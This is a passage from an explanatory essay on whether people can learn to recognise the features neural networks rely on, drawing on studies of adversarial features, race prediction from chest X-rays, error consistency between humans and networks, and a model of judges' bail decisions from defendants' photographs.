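| 100 | 0.2 × √100 = 2 | 92% |

A person who could judge three of these measurements perfectly would still perform far worse than the model, even though no single cue would be hard to see or explain.

People can also fail to learn from cues that are few and clearly visible. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) invented five categories of objects made of coloured patches. In one experiment, the objects had no consistent shape, and each group of participants had to discover a different cue. A neural network learned all four cues. People scored 99% when the cue was the colour of the whole object and 52% when it was the size of the patches. They scored 21% when it was the colour of one segment and 17% when it was the location of one coloured patch,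 both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The researchers then told new participants which kind of cue to use, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. After 300 practice trials, people were still guessing when they had to use the segment or the patch. Malhotra and colleagues think the problem was memory, since participants had to compare several colours or places on each object and remember which went with which category. If so, people might have solved the segment task at once with a card listing the colours and their categories. The experiment had only ten people per cue, and the researchers don't claim that people could never learn such features.

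### Patterns that people do not notice

Neural networks also use patterns too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied the tiny alterations that make a network misclassify a photograph. They took a collection of small pictures in ten categories, altered each one until a network assigned it to a different category, and relabeled it with that category. A picture that clearly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".

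If the alterations were meaningless, a new network trained on these pictures should have learned nothing useful. But it could classify ordinary, unaltered pictures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new labels picked at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with new labels picked by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Under a fixed rule, every picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A learner who relied on anything a person can see in the pictures would then call real dogs cats. The network must instead have learned faint patterns that also occur in real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they help with classification but a small alteration can reverse them.

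Several replies have narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that a network could get a little of its accuracy in the random version from visible features that had leaked into the alterations, so the 43.7% result is the cleaner evidence. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes such "adversarial bugs" from alterations that a new network can learn from, and attributes the bugs to blind spots in a particular network.

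Teaching people a faint pattern that real cats share could help them recognise cats, but teaching them a bug in one network would only help them predict that network's mistakes.

There is less agreement on whether people could learn the faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are connected to features people can see, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack either the visual acuity to see the patterns or the ability to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Magnifying a pattern might help if the problem is acuity, but probably not if people can't take in the pattern as a whole.

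Ilyas and colleagues did not try to teach anyone the features they call "incomprehensible to humans". They inferred that the features were incomprehensible from how the pictures look to people with no training, who also can't tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99 within each of three collections, and at least 0.95 when the researchers tested a network on a collection it had not trained on. Radiologists generally believe that people can't identify a patient's race from these images.

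No obvious explanation accounted for the result. Predictions based on body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and those based on patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Predictions that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, but removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, barely affected the networks' performance.

Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the X-rays to find out what kind of detail mattered. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on images with only the broad shapes did well until the images were badly degraded, and those trained on images with only the fine detail still did well when radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

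These tests show that both kinds of detail contain information about race. Because the researchers trained new networks on the filtered images, the tests don't show which kind a network uses when it has the whole image.

When the researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares, a network could usually do almost as well with one square as with the whole image, so the information isn't in one place either. This argues against one simple version of the weak-cue explanation, in which the nine squares carry equally strong, independent cues that add up to an AUC of 0.98. In that case, a single square would give an AUC of only about 0.75. The squares must therefore contain much of the same information, though each could still contain many weak cues.

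This redundancy might make the task easier to teach, since a learner wouldn't have to look at the whole image. But it also makes heat maps less useful, because there is no single place to mark. The researchers could not find any feature that explained the predictions.

Teaching people to recognise what the networks use could help them check medical models for bias. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers retrained only the last layer of a disease-detection network to predict race. Its AUC was 0.86, so the network had picked up information about race without anyone training it to. If such a model misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would not be able to tell.

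Nobody appears to have tried to teach people this task. The closest study is *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged patients' race from 480 X-rays and did only slightly better than guessing. A medical AI model had an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. But the researchers deliberately gave the radiologists no training, so the result doesn't show whether they could learn.

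Other research focuses on the models. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, for example, uses counterfactuals to look for hidden biases in models that read chest X-rays. Delavari and colleagues used broadly similar altered photographs to work out what to teach about retinas, so counterfactual X-rays could be a starting point for a lesson on X-rays.

### Five checks after a failure

When people fail to learn a concept, a few checks can narrow down the reason. It makes sense to do them roughly in this order, because the earlier ones are cheaper and can make the later ones unnecessary:

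| Check | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model predict the labels on new images? | There may be nothing in the images to teach | The images contain the information |
| Can a network student learn from the same lesson? | The lesson may not contain enough information | The lesson is enough for at least one kind of learner |
| Can people tell apart two images that differ only in the concept? | People may need an enlarged or exaggerated version | The trouble lies in finding, remembering or combining the cues |
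| Have people tried several different kinds of lesson? | The teaching may be at fault | The concept is more likely to be hard for people |
| Did practice continue until scores stopped rising? | The learners may need more time | They have reached the limit of this kind of training |

**Predictable labels.** The model's accuracy also indicates how accurate people could become. The categories of Greebles overlap, for example, so nobody could score 100% on them. The model should be tested on images from other sources too, because it may rely on something that merely accompanies the category. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports such a problem in networks that predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They were less accurate than earlier networks had been with X-rays, did not generalize well to other hospitals, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

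If the lesson teaches a model's outputs, that model predicts them perfectly by definition, so it is more useful to test whether a different network can learn to predict them. If that network can't, the outputs may reflect quirks of the first model.

Schut and colleagues used a neural network as a student to filter chess concepts before teaching them to grandmasters. For concepts taught with pictures, the network should already be trained on ordinary images, because 20 pictures are too few to train one from scratch. Whether the network learns a concept doesn't settle whether people can. People in Wang's experiments learned more from the lessons than the network that stood in for them, while the network in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues learned to use segments and patches that people didn't learn to use.

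Testing whether participants can tell pairs of images apart checks only their vision, so they don't need to know which category is which. They could look at two versions of one image, altered to belong to different categories, and a third image identical to one of them, then say which two match. If they can't, the alteration is too faint, and a stronger one will show whether the size of the difference is the only problem. If they can, they see a difference that could be taught, and the trouble may be memory, as it probably was with the line lengths that Patil and colleagues taught.

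Sets of examples chosen by the same algorithm count as one teaching method, because they share its assumptions about what people see. If chosen examples fail, it makes sense to try random ones, which need no design and did no worse than EXPLAIN's first attempt at teaching Chinese characters. Altered images are another option. A rule in words is also worth trying, since it worked for the pictures of chicks when labels alone had not.

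People may fail to learn a concept because they haven't practiced enough. Hegdé's experiments with mammograms showed that failure after 20 or 100 images is little evidence that people can't learn a subtle medical distinction. A flat learning curve is better evidence, but it applies only to the kind of training used, as the novices who graded liver scans showed.

By these standards, the hand X-rays don't settle whether the concept or the teaching is at fault. The labels are predictable, but only two people tried to learn them, with one kind of lesson and at most 120 images. The answer is even less certain for race, because nobody has been taught to recognise it. The coloured patches of Malhotra and colleagues come closest to showing a real human limit, since a network learned the categories and people failed even when they knew what to look for. But they had only 300 trials and no written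 key.

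## Does learning to classify show that a person understands the model's concept?

Five people learned to recognise a cluster of tumour patches an algorithm had defined, and they sorted 91% of new patches as the algorithm did. Whether they understood the algorithm's concept depends partly on what understanding requires and how they reached that score.

### Recognising as understanding

Schut and colleagues judge whether someone has learned a concept by whether they succeed on new problems. In their 2023 preprint on chess, they define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it leaves out irrelevant information. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to identify birds. They therefore test a concept by teaching it to another agent, human or machine, and checking whether that agent can use it. The grandmasters'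 scores did not depend on whether they could describe what they had learned.

Strevens (2024) similarly argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise its instances, accurately and in all their variety. A biology student who has memorised a definition but can't apply it has little grasp of the term. A dog owner who knows nothing about genetics has a good grasp of what a dog is, because she can recognise dogs.

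On this view, someone who learns a correlate of a concept instead of the concept itself hasn't necessarily failed. Most people recognise dogs by how they look and behave, though ancestry is arguably what makes an animal a dog. But the correlate has to be reliable. Pinkness helps only a little in grasping what a flamingo is, because the colour comes from the bird's diet and many flamingos are white.

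Other philosophers think understanding requires more than recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a family of views on which understanding is an ability to do things with what one knows. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Sorting new images tests something like the first ability, but it doesn't test whether a person can predict the effects of a change.

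Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that such abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Sullivan points out that even simple knowledge takes ability. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a person must be able to tell when it isn't. If they are right, a test of ability may not separate people who understand a concept from people who merely know which images it covers.

### Skilled sorters with little grasp

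Strevens himself discusses people whose skill gives them hardly any understanding. After the Second World War, physicists hired "scanners" to search photographs from particle accelerators. A good scanner could reliably pick out protons without much idea what a proton was. Strevens argues that recognition counts only if people can do it without help, and the scanners relied on physicists to produce the photographs. The people who sorted tumour patches were in a similar position, because a computer had cut out the patches for them, but the two Italian pathologists who later looked for the same feature on whole slides had to find it themselves.

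Chick sexers need no such help, but their knowledge of what a male or a female is doesn't seem to come from their sorting skill. To explain why, Strevens invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone who knows only that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29 can sort every number correctly, but countless other properties fit the same four numbers. He concludes that recognizing a property gives people a grasp of it only if they recognize it using the same knowledge that lets them think about it.

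A person who learns an unnamed machine concept from examples might meet this condition too easily. If she can think of the category only by how the examples look, she has a good grasp of whatever category she has in mind. But many rules fit the same examples, so her category may not be the model's.

### Two observers who each score 80%

One way to find out is to compare the person's mistakes with the model's. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 images correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the person will be right on 64 of the 80 images the network gets right (80%) and wrong on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong (20%). They will both be right or both be wrong on 68 images, even though they have only their accuracy in common.

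Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure how far two observers exceed this chance agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the observers' accuracies, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here are three pairs of observers who all score 80%:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
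|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| **Agreement** | **68%** | **84%** | **100%** |
| **Error consistency** | **0** | **0.5** | **1** |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two observers are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.5 is what one would expect if one of them copied half of the other's answers and gave the rest independently. Two observers can also be equally accurate without any copying, so equal accuracy alone could not show that people had picked up everything a network had learned about retinas.

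Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The average error consistency was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. A network designed to imitate the brain's visual system was no more consistent with people (0.066), and its mistakes closely matched ResNet-50's (0.711).

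Newer networks are more accurate but still make different mistakes from people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that some now match or beat people at recognising distorted images, while error consistency between people and networks ranges from 0 to 0.4.

Nobody had taught these people anything about the networks, so the figures show how much people and networks differ before any teaching. A teaching experiment could measure learners' error consistency with the model after the lesson and compare it with a control group's. If error consistency were higher among the learners, they would probably have learned some of the model's way of sorting.

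### Why shared mistakes are not proof

Two observers can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list by different steps. They therefore regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

Some images are also hard for everyone. Suppose half the images in a test are clear and half are blurred, and a person and a network each get all the clear images right and 60% of the blurred ones, so each scores 80% overall. Even if their answers on the blurred images are unrelated, they will agree on 52% of those and all of the clear ones. They therefore agree on 76% of all the images, which gives an error consistency of 0.25, not far below the figure for two people in the experiment with mixed shapes and textures.

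Unequal accuracy distorts the measure in the other direction. On silhouettes of objects, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. With those scores, error consistency can't exceed about 0.56, even if the person gets every image right that the network does. If only one observer makes mistakes, error consistency is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. It therefore can't be used for a category that exists only inside a model, such as the cluster of tumour patches, where the model is right by definition.

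Error consistency is also very noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, it would be about 0.4 on a test of 100 images, and most tests in teaching experiments are shorter than that. When they reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and networks held up, but many of the differences among networks did not.

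The amount of agreement to expect also depends on the images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when images were mildly distorted, people's error consistency with each other was fairly similar across types of distortion. Under severe distortion it varied more, and it fell most when filters removed either the fine detail or the broad shapes. Teaching experiments should therefore compare learners with each other, as well as with the model, on the same images.

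### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

A test can detect more people who would pass without understanding the model's concept if it includes enough of the model's mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items so that the reference observer is right on exactly half of them. Error consistency then equals the share of copied answers, even if the two observers' accuracies differ. Klein and colleagues had a human reference in mind, but in a lesson about a model, the reference is the model.

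When there are two categories and the model classifies half the test images correctly, chance agreement is 50% whatever the learner's accuracy. Error consistency is then the learner's accuracy at predicting the model's outputs, rescaled to account for guessing. Colin and colleagues' tests on dogs and foxes met this condition.

Predicting mistakes still doesn't show which cue a learner is using. To find that out, a test needs items for which the possible cues lead to different answers, like the images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The tumour feature allows such a test because the model's category is wider than the pathologists'. Someone who had learned to look for direct contact with fat would do well on typical patches but fail on those where the tumour cells are only near the fat. Such tests are hard to design because researchers have to guess the likely shortcuts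 in advance.

Images from a new camera or a new group of patients can separate cues that nobody thought of. If a learner has relied on the background of photographs or the colour of a slide, her accuracy may fall sharply when the images come from elsewhere. Strevens's idea of scope also supports testing learners on unfamiliar images, since people who recognise only pink flamingos don't fully grasp what a flamingo is.

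The Italian pathologists' move from digital patches to an ordinary microscope is the closest to such a test, but the study compared their scores with survival rather than with the model.

The right result on new images depends on what the lesson taught. A learner who knows the true labels should stay accurate, while one who knows the model's concept should continue to match the model's labels. If the model makes more errors on images from a different camera, for example, the second learner should be able to say which images it will get wrong.

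A researcher could test for something like the mechanic's other ability by showing learners a photograph, editing one thing in it and asking how the model's answer will change. Someone who has only a general impression of each category may not know. Finally, learners could describe what they think the model responds to, and other people could check whether the description fits.

### Naming what a model saw in faces

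In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) combined edited images with descriptions. They trained a network on police photographs to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. The network modeled the judges, and the researchers don't claim that faces reveal how defendants will behave. The photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions, although by law those decisions should depend on the defendant's risk.

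People learned little from real photographs. They saw pairs of defendants matched for sex, race and age, and guessed which one the judge had been more likely to jail. Even with feedback on the true outcomes, they were right only 51.4% of the time.

The researchers then generated artificial faces and altered each one to change the network's prediction as much as possible while keeping the face realistic. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13% to 41%. Fifty-four people each saw 50 of the resulting pairs, guessed which face was more likely to lead to jail, and then saw the answer. The answers came from the network, since no judge had seen the faces, so people were being taught the network's concept. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs, but this was measured during practice with feedback rather than on a held-out test.

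Ludwig and Mullainathan asked the participants what differed between the faces instead of judging for themselves, because they might have seen whatever they expected to see. Three research assistants then grouped the answers. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked. The researchers then made new pairs of faces that differed as little as possible in grooming and showed them to 52 other people. About 22% of this second group's comments described one face as heavier or fuller.

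Next came the check on the names. Other people, 343 for each feature, rated real police photographs for grooming or heaviness on a nine-point scale. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the network's predictions these ratings explained:

| Features | Variation in the network's predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both | 6.0% |
| Features already known, such as sex, age and race | 22.3% |
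| All of these together | 27.3% |

The two named features therefore added about five percentage points to the variation researchers could already explain, and nearly three-quarters is still unexplained. Noise in the ratings hides part of the connection, since two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. With about 11 ratings averaged for each photograph, the usual correction for this noise would raise the share explained by grooming from 2.5% to about 4%.

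The 67% overstates how much people knew about the network. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who used the average ratings for both features would pick the face the network rated higher in only about 58% of random pairs of real photographs. Edited pairs are easier because everything the network responds to can change at once, while little else does. A person who notices only the grooming can do well on them without knowing what else the network responds to.

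The names may also describe something slightly different from what the network uses. Judges were more likely to release heavy-faced defendants even after the researchers had accounted for the network's prediction. People's ratings of heaviness therefore contained information about the judges' decisions that the network's prediction did not.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance except race. The staff then guessed judges' decisions from 360 pairs of photographs. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in those decisions, and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together, the guesses and predictions explained 3.38%, slightly more than the sum of the two figures. The staff and the network were about equally accurate but seem to have used almost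 entirely different information, like the two observers whose mistakes were unrelated.

### When a skill without words is enough

Many human experts could not pass all these tests either. Chick sexers often can't say what they see, but people still accept that they have learned their trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give reasons. A chick sexer may know a chick's sex without being able to say how, but it would be strange to say that someone understood the American Civil War and couldn't explain any of it. Stephen Grimm holds that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate. It seems unfair to demand explanations from people who learned a skill from a machine but not from apprentices who learned it from a human expert.

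People can also explain a concept without understanding it. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that people often believe they understand how a helicopter takes off when they are very wrong. So a learner's description of a machine concept needs to be checked, as Ludwig and Mullainathan checked theirs.

The importance of being able to describe a learned concept depends on what the skill is for. People can label images, look for a sign of cancer on a slide or choose a chess move without being able to explain how, provided that someone checks the results against what happens. The Italian pathologists' scores would have been just as useful if the pathologists had been unable to describe the feature. A skill that people can't explain is also enough to show that they can perceive a distinction that a model makes.

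Microscope AI, as proposed, requires people to use a model's knowledge to reason about new situations, and learning to classify is not enough for that. They would also need to know what a pattern depends on to judge whether it will still hold after they act.

Checking a model's reasoning also requires more than skill at classifying. Someone could learn purely by practice to match the judge network's predictions of whom a judge will jail, without noticing that she was counting untidy hair against people. Once somebody names the feature, a lawyer can argue that grooming is not evidence of risk. But the named features account for too little of the network's reasoning to show that the rest is sound.

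If a model has a hidden fault, close agreement between a student and the model may even be a bad sign. A student who learned from a biased model to distinguish two grasses might also learn to rely on the background, as the model does, and would then approve the decisions she was supposed to question. Asking her what the model would do if the same plant were in a different field might reveal the problem.
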